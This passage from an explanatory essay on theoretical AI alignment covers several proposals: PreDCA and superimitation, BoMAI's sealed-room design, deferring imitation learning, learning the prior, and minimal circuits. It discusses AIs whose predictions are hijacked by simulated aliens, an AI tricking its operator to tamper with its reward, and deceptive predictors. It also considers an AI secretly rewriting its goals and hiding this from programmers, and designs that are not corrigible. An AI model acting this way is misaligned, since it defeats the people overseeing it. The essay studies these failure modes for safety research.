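Once the AI is confident it has identified its precursors, it won't defer to them more than their inferred utility function requires. Kosoy listed this among her main concerns, along with possible conceptual gaps in the definition of a precursor and the difficulty of building the classifier. PreDCA isn't designed to make the AI corrigible, which means willing to let people correct it or switch it off. Kosoy thinks corrigibility is too poorly defined for her to be sure that it needs solving. She hoped tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning would reduce the danger.

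This seems the most serious practical weakness, because correction would fail where Alice most needed it. If the AI has mistaken a simulator for its user, it would treat Alice's "stop" as a request from somebody it doesn't serve. Even if it has correctly identified Alice but misunderstood her values, it may be so confident in its inference that one message changes very little.

Soto also worried that an AI with a fixed goal would preserve the quirks of present-day people. Kosoy didn't consider such lock-in a meaningful concern, because if her own values include letting humanity develop, an AI that serves those values will allow it. That is a fair answer if the AI infers her values accurately, but it doesn't help with a value that the AI misses.

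Other critics asked whether an attacker has to be inside a hypothesis. PreDCA assumes that the AI learns only a model of the world and then calculates its actions from that model. Kosoy inferred that any unwanted agent that arises during learning must be part of a hypothesis, where it would look like a simulator. One commenter objected that a real AI can't check every hypothesis, so it will use complicated shortcuts, which might themselves contain an unwanted agent. Kosoy replied that the AI would use an algorithm with a proof, or at least a well-supported conjecture, that it finds the correct hypothesis with high probability. Nobody has such an algorithm for an AI this capable. She believes deep learning has guarantees that researchers don't yet understand, and that they will have to either find and modify them or develop a different algorithm.

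### From precursors to superimitation

By 2023 Kosoy had renamed the protocol Physicalist Superimitation. A superimitator receives another agent's policy and pursues that agent's goals, but much more effectively. For each hypothesis, the AI now identifies all the agents and looks for the user among them. It discards the hypothesis if there is no user or more than one, and otherwise infers the user's utility function. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility across the remaining hypotheses. This version drops the classifier for malign precursors, so it depends more on the agreement conjecture.

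Kosoy also describes an optional step in which the possible users from different hypotheses bargain over the policy. Each brings their own beliefs and values, and if they can't agree, the AI keeps the policy it has already chosen. This would make acausal trade possible, but it would also let a simulator join the bargaining if the search for users didn't rule out its hypothesis.

The simplest version assumes that Alice is the only agent in the room when the AI starts. Kosoy compares getting this wrong to *The Fly*, in which a scientist tests a teleporter without noticing that an insect is in it with him. If Alice's cat is watching the screen and the AI counts it as an agent, the AI discards the true hypothesis because it has two users. If the AI sets its standard for agency so high that Alice doesn't qualify, it also rejects the true hypothesis, this time because no user is left.

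The underlying theory also restricted what the AI could value. A physicalist agent could never prefer that a computation not run, a condition Kosoy called the monotonicity principle. If Alice thinks a simulation of somebody in agony is worse than no simulation, her AI couldn't represent that preference. Kosoy thought the practical effect might be small, since the AI would have little reason to run such simulations, but she later called the restriction by far the biggest problem with the framework. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) presents a version without it, which Kosoy considers an apparently satisfactory solution. She has since renamed the framework Formal Computational Realism and the protocol Computational Superimitation, or COSI.

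Most of the recent work concerns the foundations. Kosoy has written about a form of learning in which a predictor may give several answers at once, and Appel is the first author of a paper on guarantees for decisions based on sets of probability distributions. Both topics are relevant to how an AI could learn with limited computing power. The protocol needs an account of this but doesn't supply one. In 2023, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* placed the protocol at the first of three stages, an informal model. A rigorous toy model and then a realistic model were still to come. The work from 2025 and 2026 repairs and extends the theory, but it doesn't include a proof that the AI would find Alice.

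A critic hoped that Kosoy and Appel wouldn't decide on their own that they had solved alignment and then build a superintelligence. Kosoy, speaking for herself and the research group CORAL, replied that she does hope to build one based on COSI or a successor. First, she wants a much more developed theory, assumptions checked against physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology, and experiments on scaled-down models. She would support a global moratorium that also bound her own group. Without one, she wouldn't wait for academic consensus if other projects were about to produce an unaligned superintelligence.

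## Narrowing the prior and asking a human when hypotheses disagree

PreDCA protects Alice by changing how the AI identifies its principal. Two other defences keep the goal the same and change the induction, which is how the AI weighs its hypotheses and acts on them. One gives less weight to programs that need a lot of computation, and the other makes the AI ask a real person whenever its leading hypotheses disagree. Michael Cohen, who disputed Christiano's argument about the universal prior, worked with colleagues on formal versions of both.

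### Charging for time and memory

The universal prior doesn't penalise running time, so a program can spend trillions of years growing a civilisation without losing weight. If a program's weight is instead 2^−L divided by the number of steps it takes, where L is its length in bits, each doubling of the running time lowers its weight as much as one extra bit of length. A simulator's program that is 20 bits shorter than an honest one then has less weight than the honest one if it takes more than 2^20 (about a million) times as long.

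The program that contains the simulators should take longer to run than one that predicts Alice directly. It has to simulate a universe until intelligent life evolves, and the inhabitants then have to predict Alice by running some method on computers inside that universe. A direct program could run the same method without simulating the universe.

In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Jessica Taylor didn't expect this penalty to be enough. A program could contain a general reasoner that estimates how likely Earth is to be under alien control and predicts accordingly, without simulating the aliens in full. Such a program might be both short and fast. A commenter asked how the reasoner could know what the aliens would write without simulating them. Steiner raised the same doubt, and Kosoy replied that a rough idea of what simulators want could be enough, which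 applies here too.

A strong penalty, like a fixed time limit, also removes the program that simulates the ordinary universe. The defence then works only if honest approximations of Alice outweigh dishonest ones.

### A reward-seeker in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) applies a memory penalty to a design called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI). The AI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and a reward between 0 and 1. Each episode has a fixed number of steps. If the operator asks to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and all remaining rewards are 0.

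BoMAI maximizes only its reward in the current episode. Taking over the world would gain it nothing, because its actions can't affect anything outside until that episode's rewards are fixed. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead, more often when BoMAI expects to learn a lot from it. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

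If Alice is the operator, BoMAI only maximises the number she types and doesn't try to work out what she wants. But it still has to choose between explanations that fit the same data. In one world-model, the reward is whatever the operator types, while in another it is whatever the computer's memory holds, which somebody could alter after the episode. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the two models have made identical predictions. An AI that believed the second would have a reason to trick the operator into starting a process in the outside world that later changed the memory.

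Cohen and colleagues try to favor the first model by penalizing memory use during an episode. Each world-model has ℓ cells of memory during an episode and unlimited memory between episodes. Its prior weight includes a factor of β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1, so needing more cells lowers the weight. A model in which only the room changes during an episode can track just the room, then update the rest of the world between episodes, when memory is unlimited. A model in which the AI's actions affect its reward through the outside world also has to track outside events during the episode, so it should need more cells.

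Suppose the honest model needs 1,000 cells and the harmful one needs 1,010, but the harmful one is 60 bits simpler in other respects. If β is 1/2, each cell adds a one-bit penalty, so the 10 extra cells reduce the harmful model's advantage to 50 bits. If β is 1/1,024, the penalty is ten bits per cell, and the honest model is ahead by 40 bits.

According to the safety theorem, BoMAI's most probable world-model is benign from some episode onwards, with a probability that approaches one as β approaches zero. In a benign model, an episode's rewards don't depend on outside events that the AI's actions in that episode caused.

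The theorem assumes that the prior gives some weight to the true environment. It also relies on what Cohen and colleagues call the Space Requirements Assumption, that any harmful model with nearly perfect predictions uses more memory than a perfectly accurate model. With enough data, BoMAI's leading model becomes nearly perfect, and if β is small enough, it eventually uses no more memory than the true model. A nearly perfect harmful model would use more, so the leading model must be benign.

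Most of the difficulty is therefore in the assumption. To support it, Cohen and colleagues looked at AI agents that scored above the median on the public OpenAI Gym leaderboard and found that they used more memory in larger environments. This supports the general idea that bigger systems take more memory to model, but it is weak evidence about a hypothesis that contains a civilisation trying to save memory.

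The theorem also doesn't establish when the safe period begins. A commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, the LessWrong post that presented an earlier version, noted that the result allows aliens to cause trouble any finite number of times. Their model loses weight whenever it predicts wrongly, so they must eventually stop, but one success could be enough. Cohen suspected that BoMAI would be unambitious for its whole lifetime, though he had proved it only in the limit.

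### The objections that won prizes

Cohen offered prizes for comments on the post and paid $365 for eight of them. The version under discussion penalised running time instead of memory, and the most serious objections were that this wouldn't keep the simulators out.

Wei Dai won the largest prize, $120, for an argument that starts from quantum mechanics. An exact simulation of human physics could take exponentially long on an ordinary computer, so a time penalty would rank it far below faster approximations. The shortest of these might consist of an alien superintelligence that had invented efficient ways to predict the operator.

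Cohen replied that a program that simulates aliens who run a prediction method must be slower than a program that runs the method directly. Dai answered that the simulating program could also be much shorter. Writing out a good method for predicting humans might take many bits, while describing a universe in which somebody discovers the method might take few. If each doubling of running time carries a penalty of one bit, a program that is 1,000 bits shorter but takes about 1,000 times as long is still about 990 bits ahead. Dai compared this to a robot stranded on a planet without technology. The shortest program that gets the robot to another star is probably a general intelligence that works out how to leave, because a list of all the inventions it needs would be far longer.

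Cohen guessed that an efficient approximation of quantum physics, if one exists, would have its own concise mathematical description. If so, having the aliens discover it would not shorten the program much. Dai's argument shows that slowness alone can't exclude the aliens, but neither he nor Cohen could show which program is shorter.

Christiano won $35 for a similar argument about approximations. Suppose the laws of physics take 1,000 bits to describe, and a fast approximation takes a million. A program that writes out the approximation needs a million bits. Aliens can start from the 1,000-bit laws and derive the approximation by reasoning, so a program containing them is shorter if it can describe them in fewer than 999,000 bits. Cohen replied that a program could do the same scientific reasoning without any plan to deceive, and that leaving out the plan should make it shorter. Christiano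 thought that a short program capable of good science would probably contain agents with goals, which would bring back the original problem.

Christiano won $90 for another comment, in which he pointed out a loophole in the time penalty. The penalty applied to the machine that made the predictions but not to the program that wrote the machine's description. The program could therefore work out the predictions for the first N episodes in advance, for every possible sequence of actions and observations, and store them in a table that the machine could look up in very little time. By his estimate, the penalty would start to matter only when N was larger than any number that a program of about a trillion bits could print.

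Cohen conceded the point. He thought there was perhaps a one-in-five chance that agents with goals would dominate this version at some stage, which he considered very high. He soon changed the prior, and the final version of the paper uses the memory penalty instead of the time penalty.

The memory penalty may leave a smaller loophole, because it doesn't count memory used between episodes. A civilisation that runs between episodes couldn't fit a complete table of predictions into the ℓ cells, but it could prepare a compact predictor that does fit. The Space Requirements Assumption has to settle whether such a predictor could also be harmful.

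Choosing the strength of the penalty is also a problem. In the version with a time penalty, if β is tiny, the best model copies random bits to its output, since almost nothing is faster. As β rises, the models become more useful, and at some point they may become dangerous. Cohen suggested starting with a low β and increasing it gradually. Dai replied that nobody knows how wide the safe range is, or whether the AI would be capable enough to be useful anywhere within it. People can't find the upper end by trial and error if going past it could be catastrophic.

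Christiano thought the case for a computation penalty was good only if the penalty was so steep that simplicity hardly counted, because it would then rule out all reasoning. Taylor reports his related suggestion that neural networks without weight sharing are probably benign. In these networks, each step of the computation needs its own stored settings, so a longer chain of reasoning needs a correspondingly longer description. Large networks that reuse their settings, and so can run something like the Game of Life, have the same problem as the universal prior. Giving up reuse could sacrifice much of a network's efficiency.

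Even with a benign world-model, BoMAI could cause harm. Dai won $40 for suggesting that the AI might get high rewards by convincing the operator of a mistaken world view, which the operator would then spread. The spread would be accidental, since BoMAI's objective doesn't include anything that happens after the episode. Cohen thought such an accident was unlikely to be catastrophic, because nothing would be optimising for the damage.

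### Acting only where the hypotheses agree

A different approach accepts that harmful hypotheses will be in the prior and limits what they can do. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an imitator that tries to act as a human demonstrator would. If Alice is the demonstrator, each hypothesis is a model of how she behaves. At every step, the imitator does the following:

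1. Rank the models by their current probability.
2. Keep each model whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the models ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more models.
3. For each possible action, take the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives it.
4. Choose an action with those probabilities, and use whatever probability is left over to ask Alice to choose.

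Suppose two models remain, an honest one and one that contains a simulator.

| What Alice might type | Honest model | Simulator's model | Chance that the imitator types it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| "No" | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| "Take the data centre" | 0% | 30% | 0% |

The chances in the last column add up to 70%, so the imitator asks Alice the other 30% of the time. An ordinary Bayesian predictor would average the two models by weight. If the simulator's model had a million times as much weight as the honest model, the predictor would type "Take the data centre" almost 30% of the time. The imitator never types this without asking Alice while the honest model is on the list, however small that model's weight is.

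This is a large improvement on the computation penalties, because the honest model only has to stay on the list, and nobody has to show that it is the most probable one. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays on the list forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. If w is one in a million and α is one in 100 million, this probability is at least 99%.

They also bound how often the imitator asks for help. Let q be the probability of asking at a given step, and A the number of possible actions. Then

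expected sum of q³ over all steps ≤ A × α^−3 × (24/w + 12)

Since the sum is finite, q has to shrink towards zero, but this doesn't bound the number of questions. If q falls as one over the square root of the number of steps, the sum of its cubes is finite even though the imitator asks infinitely many questions.

The bound is also very large when w is small, because α has to be smaller than w and the bound therefore grows roughly as the fourth power of 1/w. With two possible actions and the values above, it is about 5 × 10^31. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence a weakness and don't know whether a better proof could reduce it.

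In practice the imitator may ask much less often. Their toy example is a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, with about half a million models of how she chooses. Each run has 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which call for a recommendation. Over 20 runs, the imitator asked her an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. If the models start with equal weights, the theorem's bound on the number of questions is about 2 × 10^50. However, none of the half-million models was deceptive, so the example doesn't show how many questions simulators could force.

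Another theorem is that an event that would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stays unlikely with the imitator in charge. The bound grows roughly with the square of the number of steps and the fourth power of 1/w, so the protection weakens quickly as the run gets longer and w gets smaller. With the values above and a run of 1,000 steps, the bound is uninformative unless Alice's own chance of causing the event is below e^(−3.6 trillion). The simple rule in the table is more reassuring here because it completely blocks any action that Alice would never take according to the true model.

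All these results assume that one of the models describes Alice exactly. Cohen and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic in many settings. If the closest model is slightly wrong, evidence will count against it and could remove it from the list. To choose α, the programmers also need a rough idea of w, which Cohen and colleagues have no general method for estimating.

### The price of a 20-bit disadvantage

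The discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that announced the imitator, was mostly about how many questions the imitator would need to ask. Christiano described a hard case with N models of the human, one correct and the others harmful. If each harmful model departs from the correct one at a different moment, each question may eliminate only one model, so the imitator needs about N questions. If all the models start with equal weight w, N is 1/w. He thought w was probably less than 2^(−10^14), which would mean more than 2^(10^14) questions.

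Cohen replied that most wrong models would be eliminated quickly, even if there were an enormous number of them. If half of the remaining models predict a different next observation from the other half, a single answer removes half of them. The models that are hard to eliminate are those that could predict Alice perfectly but give a wrong prediction at a chosen moment. Their weight relative to the true model is therefore what matters.

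Kosoy sketched a simpler algorithm that makes this dependence explicit. It predicts one bit at a time for a human who behaves deterministically. Let ε be an upper limit on the total prior weight of the harmful hypotheses, and δ a lower limit on the weight of the true one. The algorithm predicts a 0 if the hypotheses that predict 0 outweigh those that predict 1 by more than ε, since the harmful hypotheses alone couldn't produce such a lead. It does the same for a 1. It also makes a prediction if all the surviving hypotheses agree, and otherwise it asks. The number of questions is roughly

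log(1/ε) + ε/δ

Early on, each question removes about half of the remaining weight, which gives the logarithm. Once the remaining weight is close to ε, each question might remove only one hypothesis. At the start, Kosoy discards every hypothesis with weight below δ, so at most about ε/δ hypotheses are left to remove by then.

If the harmful hypotheses outweigh the truth by 20 bits, ε/δ is 2^20, or 1,048,576. Alice would need about six years to answer that many questions, at one a minute for eight hours a day with no days off. That is a lot of work, but conceivable for the most important decision anyone will ever make. In Taylor's example, where the human thinks for a year before answering, the same number of questions would take about a million years.

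Each further bit doubles the number of questions needed. Christiano thought there was a significant probability that the disadvantage is 100 bits or more, which would take at least 10^30 questions. He argued that a difference of 100 bits would be unsurprising if the models are a trillion bits long. Cohen's best guess was that the honest model is shorter, as he had argued about the universal prior.

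Cohen also pointed out that a single correct answer from the human refutes a harmful model, even one with a million times the weight of the truth. The AI would need to ask a million questions only if about a million models deviated at different times. Christiano answered that if one harmful model is 100 bits shorter than the honest one, there should be around 2^100 others that are also shorter, since one can add junk bits to it. But copies that differ only in junk bits make the same predictions, so one answer would refute them all. The extra bits increase the number of questions only if they change when the model deviates.

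Cohen and Christiano disagreed about whether harmful models would spread out in this way. Cohen expected many of them to choose the same few important moments, so each question would remove a large share of them. A model gains nothing by using up Alice's patience for the benefit of others. Christiano replied that a competent model would avoid a moment when so many others were deviating that a question was almost certain. Neither argument settles the matter. While the true model is on the list, deviating at *any* moment leads to a question, and it isn't clear what a harmful model would then prefer.

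Kosoy proposed reducing the disadvantage with a different prior. Like the universal prior, it favours simple physical laws, but its distribution over rules for reading the AI's inputs allows long rules if they are easy to compute. Simulators would then gain little from making their output easy to read. Christiano found this approach scary, since any other mistake in the prior might leave a gap that an attacker could use. Kosoy thought that most mistakes would hurt the simulators' hypotheses about as much as the true one.

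Deferral is also hard to apply to a trained neural network. Training normally produces one network, not a ranked list of hypotheses, and keeping about ε/δ hypotheses running would multiply the computation needed for every prediction. Kosoy suggested training a varied population of networks and checking whether they agree. Another participant doubted that this would help much, because networks trained in the same way tend to make the same mistakes. Christiano also worried that many AIs might stop to ask at the same moment, when waiting could itself be dangerous.

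Cohen remains optimistic about imitation. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) disputes six arguments that an advanced AI trained to imitate humans could cause extinction. One is Christiano's 2016 argument, which the paper calls the Cartesian Demon Argument. The paper concludes that such an AI probably wouldn't cause extinction, which is a weaker claim than a guarantee that it would predict Alice correctly.

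### Real planets in place of simulations

Some of the problems Taylor lists would remain even if someone repaired the universal prior. Suppose the AI's induction correctly accounts for the AI being a physical machine that reasons about the world, so simulators no longer benefit from the anthropic update. Aliens could still build many real machines of the same kind, give them Alice's record, and follow it with whatever bits they liked. Taylor calls this simulation warfare. As in probable environment hacking, the copies would outnumber the original, so the AI would have good reason to expect the aliens' bits next.

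Teaching the AI to ignore simulations would not be enough, because the aliens could use real planets, which Taylor calls zoos. They would set up a planet like Earth, with real people on it, and send tiny robots to change what the human in the sealed room types. A computation penalty gives little protection here. The zoo and the natural Earth can exist in the same universe under the same laws, so simulating one may take about as much time and memory as simulating the other.

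Taylor considered giving more weight to planets whose decisions affect more of the universe, since a natural Earth probably has more influence than a zoo. But the AI would need a measure of which parts of the universe matter before it had learned anything about the universe. If that measure overrated some worthless region, the aliens could give their zoos control of it. Taylor was pessimistic about getting the measure right and reported that Christiano was too.

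Deferral handles zoos better. When the imitator on Earth asks a question, the real Alice answers it, and her answer refutes every zoo hypothesis that predicted something else, so the imitator doesn't have to know whether it is on Earth. It still has to keep the true model on its list of hypotheses, and it could have to ask an enormous number of questions if there are many zoos whose owners interfere at different times.

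It also needs a question that Alice can answer, and she can't report what she would decide after a thousand years of reflection. A commenter on Taylor's list suggested a more modest target. The AI would infer only what Alice is trying to achieve over the period in which the honest and harmful hypotheses agree about her behaviour, and heavily discount anything later. Another commenter compared this to KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, in which a predictor may decline to answer. The same commenter thought the suggestion was a decent approach for people content to start with an AI that learns only such intermediate goals.

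## Learning the prior from human judgement

Computation penalties and requests for help both start from a prior that nobody would choose to represent their own beliefs. In 2020 Christiano proposed giving the AI a prior that people would endorse. He explained what he thinks is wrong with the usual priors in "Better priors as a safety problem" and described a way to replace them in "Learning the prior". *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a critical review from 2022, sets out the argument of both posts.

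### The prior inside a neural network

Many different settings of a neural network would fit the same training data, and the training method reaches some of them more easily than others. This bias acts as an implicit prior. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* gives the example of an AI trained to fetch a coin that always lies at the end of a game level. "Go to the coin" and "go to the end of the level" earn the same reward, so the network's prior alone determines which goal it learns.

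Christiano had two worries about this prior. One concerns questions whose answers nobody can check. A network could learn to give either the most accurate answer or the one people would find most convincing. Both policies do equally well in training, and the second may be simpler. That would put AIs that serve people at a disadvantage. Alice needs honest answers about whether a plan is good for her, while an AI that only pursues influence can use everything its network has learned without explaining any of it.

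Christiano also worried that the network might contain an agent that predicts well only while doing so serves its own goals. He saw the universal prior argument as an extreme case, in which the simulated agents reason from a better prior than the one that contains them. If the AI's own prior were as good as theirs, they would have no advantage. He therefore preferred to fix the prior rather than guard against the consequences of a bad one, though he was unsure how serious the problem would be in practice.

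### Searching for background knowledge

Nobody can write down a human prior in full, so Christiano's method consults people about one body of claims at a time. Let D be a set of past cases, each with a question *x* and its correct answer *y*. Let *z* be a text of background claims about the world. The method looks for the *z* with the highest score:

score(z) = log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

Prior(*z*) is how probable people consider the text before they see the data. P(*y* | *x*, *z*) is the probability they would give to the correct answer if they took the text as true. The sum covers every case in D, but a person only has to consider one case at a time, because computers do the adding and searching.

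Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, restated a simplified version of the method with an example about dogs. Her labellers know what dogs are but can't name the breeds. In the labelled photos every husky stands on snow, while some of the huskies in the new photos stand on grass. A network might learn that a husky is a picture with many white pixels in its lower half. People would find it far more plausible that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. The procedure is as follows:

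1. People judge how plausible various versions of *z* are, and a model learns to imitate their judgements.
2. People judge how probable each photo's label would be if *z* were true, and a second model learns to imitate them.
3. A search uses the two models to find the *z* with the highest score. People keep judging the versions it reaches, so that the models stay accurate there.
4. People use the winning text to label a random sample of the new photos.
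5. A final model learns to label the remaining new photos as those people would.

The final model only has to imitate people's answers on photos from the same collection. It doesn't have to work out what snow implies about grass, because people did that when they applied the text. Barnes called the method more of a research proposal than an algorithm, and neither she nor Christiano reported an experiment with it.

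### Breaking the tie with a simulator

Suppose D contains a thousand yes-or-no questions that Alice has answered, and one of the new questions is whether the AI should seize the data centre. An ordinary text describes Alice and her opinions. A simulation text adds that the answers come from a replica of her office, whose owner will answer yes to the new question. With either text, a reader gives each recorded answer a probability of 90%. If people give the ordinary text a prior probability of one half and the simulation text about one in a million, the scores in bits are:

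| Text | Log prior | Log likelihood of 1,000 answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −1 | −152 | −153 |
| Simulation | −20 | −152 | −172 |

The ordinary text wins by 19 bits, or about 500,000 to 1. Under the universal prior, program length would determine the winner instead.

Human judgement can overcome only a small difference in how well the texts predict. If readers of the simulation text gave each answer a probability of 92% instead of 90%, that text would gain about 32 bits and beat the ordinary text by 13. The search could restore the tie by copying the detail about Alice that caused the improvement into the ordinary text, provided it made sense without a simulator.

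Choosing a single text also differs from Bayesian updating, which would keep the simulation text at a probability of about 0.0002%. Dropping that text prevents an unlikely simulator from controlling the AI by offering an enormous reward, but the same rule would discard a true text that came second. Christiano wanted *z* to express uncertainty, for instance by giving a range for an unknown quantity. *Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that the concrete versions of the method still seem to find one best hypothesis.

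The example assumes that people find the simulation text implausible, but some may not. In the discussion of his first post, Christiano said that most people like us are in simulations if one simply counts copies, but he thought the answer was unclear under a more realistic weighting. The judgement would at least come from people, though, and not from the AI's view of its own importance. In Matolcsi's story, the farmer's view would prevail over the Oracle's. Kosoy's agreement conjecture has a similar aim, but Christiano's AI would get its prior directly from people.

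### A text too large to read

To compete with an ordinary network, *z* must contain everything useful the network could learn from the data. Christiano imagined *z* as a library of books, or as a text so long that another model would have to produce its words on request. People would need help working with something that large, either from amplification, in which they delegate parts of a question to AI assistants, or from debate, in which AIs argue and a person judges.

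Filan (2021) interviewed Barnes about how imitative generalisation could add to debate. Her 2021 post explains that if an answer depends on patterns across a huge dataset, debaters without *z* might have to argue through the whole dataset each time somebody asks such a question. The search for *z* extracts the lessons from the dataset once, so debaters can reuse them.

*Notes on Learning the Prior* says a large *z* is fairly easy to use, because one prediction may need only a few of its pages. It seems much harder to judge how plausible the whole text is. If a text makes 1,000 independent claims and each is 99% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is about one in 23,000. Real claims depend on one another, so people can't just multiply their probabilities.

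Geoffrey Irving, who examined the problem with Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger in 2022, hoped that judgements about small groups of claims might be enough. *Notes on Learning the Prior* gives a counterexample with a four-sided die. One text contains the claims that the roll is "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "1 or 4". Another has the same first two claims, but its third is "2 or 3". In both texts, each claim has a probability of one half, and any two are both true with probability one quarter. The first text's claims are all true if the die shows a 1, but the second text's claims can never all be true. A person who checks claims in pairs can't tell the texts apart, and a dishonest debater could use the pairs as evidence for the impossible text.

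The same trick works with larger groups. Irving also noted that a model can produce a long chain of sentences, each only slightly different from the next, so a claim may depend on very many others. A simulation text could therefore spread its account of the simulator over thousands of claims that each look harmless. Irving and Shah wanted to know which patterns of dependence allow such deception, so that people could forbid those arguments or prove that a short rebuttal always exists. Barnes suggested that people might only need to judge whether a change makes *z* more or less plausible, but she didn't know how much this would help.

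### A text that is persuasive and false

The search favours texts that people believe, so it can go wrong in the same way as Armstrong's search for good worlds. Data give some protection because a false text usually leads to bad predictions. But a careful simulation text predicts D well, so only people's judgement can stop the AI from adopting it.

Barnes also considered replacing most of the text with a neural network whose parts carry written labels. Somebody who couldn't describe a husky could then rely on parts labelled "pointy ears" or "fluffy coat". But the search might label a snow detector as a husky detector, since a snow detector would do just as well on the training photos. People would have to notice that it responds to snow and ignores ears, tail and coat. They have a good chance of noticing this with dogs, but it would be much harder in a network that predicts how proteins fold,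 or what a civilisation in another universe would do.

In the comments on Barnes's post, Richard Ngo objected that people are bad at assigning probabilities even to simple statements, which is why they need science. Barnes answered that nobody has a better prior than the best judgement of people with AI help, and that if those people trusted the network's prior more than their own, they could adopt it. This reply is weaker than it sounds for simulators, because no experiment will correct a mistaken prior when both explanations predict the same results.

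The models that imitate people are also neural networks with their own priors. In a discussion of Christiano's proposal, one commenter imagined a model trained on N human answers that then answers 10N more questions from the same collection. If each answer has a 1/(10N) chance of being catastrophic, the model has about a 90% chance of giving no catastrophic answers in training and about a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that his method limits only the average error and that something else would have to deal with rare failures. Another commenter asked how an AI could learn a benign prior from a malign one, since any agent hidden in the malign prior would try to corrupt the benign one. *Notes on Learning the Prior* also finds no strong argument that the method removes hidden goals.

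### Could the smallest circuit be deceptive?

The hope behind computation penalties is that limiting computation will eliminate hidden agents. In *Open question* (2018), Christiano made this precise by asking whether the smallest Boolean circuit that predicts a person to a given accuracy could contain an agent that predicts well only for its own purposes. A Boolean circuit is a network of simple logic gates that each operate once, so a small circuit can't do much computation.

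Christiano suspected, but couldn't prove, that the smallest circuit that predicts well wouldn't contain an agent that reasons about whether to predict well. That reasoning uses gates, so a circuit that predicted well without it would need fewer. Most of the obvious ways to construct the smaller circuit fail because someone could scramble the agent's circuit so thoroughly that no efficient method would find the part to remove.

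Hubinger argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that the hope that minimal circuits won't be deceptive fails if the circuit itself does machine learning. Suppose a circuit has to predict any of a billion people from a sample of their typing. Storing a separate predictor for each person would take too many gates, so the smallest circuit might contain a learning method that builds a predictor from each sample. The size requirement applies to the whole circuit, not to the predictors it builds. If the quickest learning method searches for *simple* predictors, it might build a deceptive predictor for one of these people.

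Hubinger's formal argument combines many tasks into one, so that the smallest circuit for the combined task is the one that solves them all by learning. If that circuit produces a deceptive policy on any of them, it is also deceptive on the combined task. The reduction is valid, but it assumes that learning gives the smallest circuit and that learning sometimes produces deception, which are the two points in dispute. One critic thought the smallest circuit would contain good ready-made rules instead. Hubinger replied that stored solutions take up too much space when there are enough tasks. Another commenter observed that the proof uses no property of deception and would work for any other behaviour.

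Ordinary training doesn't look for the smallest circuit anyway. Developers usually choose a network's size in advance, and Christiano noted that most realistic learning methods strongly favour simplicity, for example by reusing the same settings in many places. Hubinger cautioned that the argument about simple programs doesn't directly apply to actual machine learning systems. The coin example shows that trained networks do face ties that only their priors can break, but it gives no reason to think that those priors favour outside simulators.

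### What became of the proposal

By April 2021, Barnes had admitted that she and her colleagues didn't have "anything in mind here that actually seems like it would work" (quoted in *Notes on Learning the Prior*). About a year after his original post, Christiano had largely given up on making *z* a vast text produced by another model, and expected it instead to resemble the structure of the unaligned network itself. Irving reached a similar view in 2022.

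If *z* is more or less the network, people have to understand what the network has learned, which is the aim of interpretability research. Barnes had already compared her method with "microscope AI", a proposal to extract knowledge from a trained network by studying it, without ever letting it act. In a section headed "Is it time to give up?", *Notes on Learning the Prior* considers working directly on interpretability instead and leaves the question open.

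Hubinger turned to experiments. AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024) covers his work at Anthropic on models that researchers deliberately misalign to learn how the misalignment arises and whether they can remove it. *What just happened?* (2026) describes a broader "pragmatic alignment" paradigm at the leading AI companies and argues that it helped them advance AI capabilities in the name of safety. Christiano's proposal probably had little to offer researchers working that way, because several theoretical problems had to be solved before anyone could build it. No published work has demonstrated the proposal, even on a small problem like the huskies.

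## AI designs that disregard the hypothesis of being simulated

With a learned prior, people judge how plausible simulators are. Designers could instead try to build Alice's AI so that the simulation hypothesis can't change what it does. They could limit what the AI thinks about, or change its prior, its objective or its policy towards simulators.

| Design | Can the AI conclude that it is probably in a simulation? | Why a simulator gains nothing |
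|---|---|---|
| Topic ban | No, because it never considers the question | The AI has no model of the simulator to react to |
| Atheist prior | No, because those hypotheses start with no weight | The AI attributes its inputs to the ordinary world |
| Zero weighting | Yes | Nothing that happens in a simulation counts towards the AI's objective |
| Refusal policy | Yes | The AI won't do what the simulator wants, whatever the offer |

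"Atheist prior" is Vanessa Kosoy's term. The other names are only labels.

### A ban on thinking about aliens

In Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences*, Yudkowsky argues that the first advanced AIs should not think about aliens at all. He lists several dangers besides probable environment hacking. An AI might model a hostile superintelligence in enough detail to effectively run it, and the superintelligence might then escape from the model. The AI might also predict that a paperclip-maximising AI elsewhere will do something terrible unless the first AI rewrites its own goal to favour paperclips and hides the change from its programmers. A detailed model of an alien civilisation might also contain conscious beings whom the AI could harm, which Yudkowsky calls mindcrime.

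The ban would deal with all of these dangers, and he doesn't think it would make a limited AI less useful. He knows of no task that requires an AI to think about distant superintelligences, unless the AI is a "Sovereign", meaning a fully autonomous AI that acts on its own judgement. For example, Alice's AI can write her a textbook without considering what lives in other galaxies.

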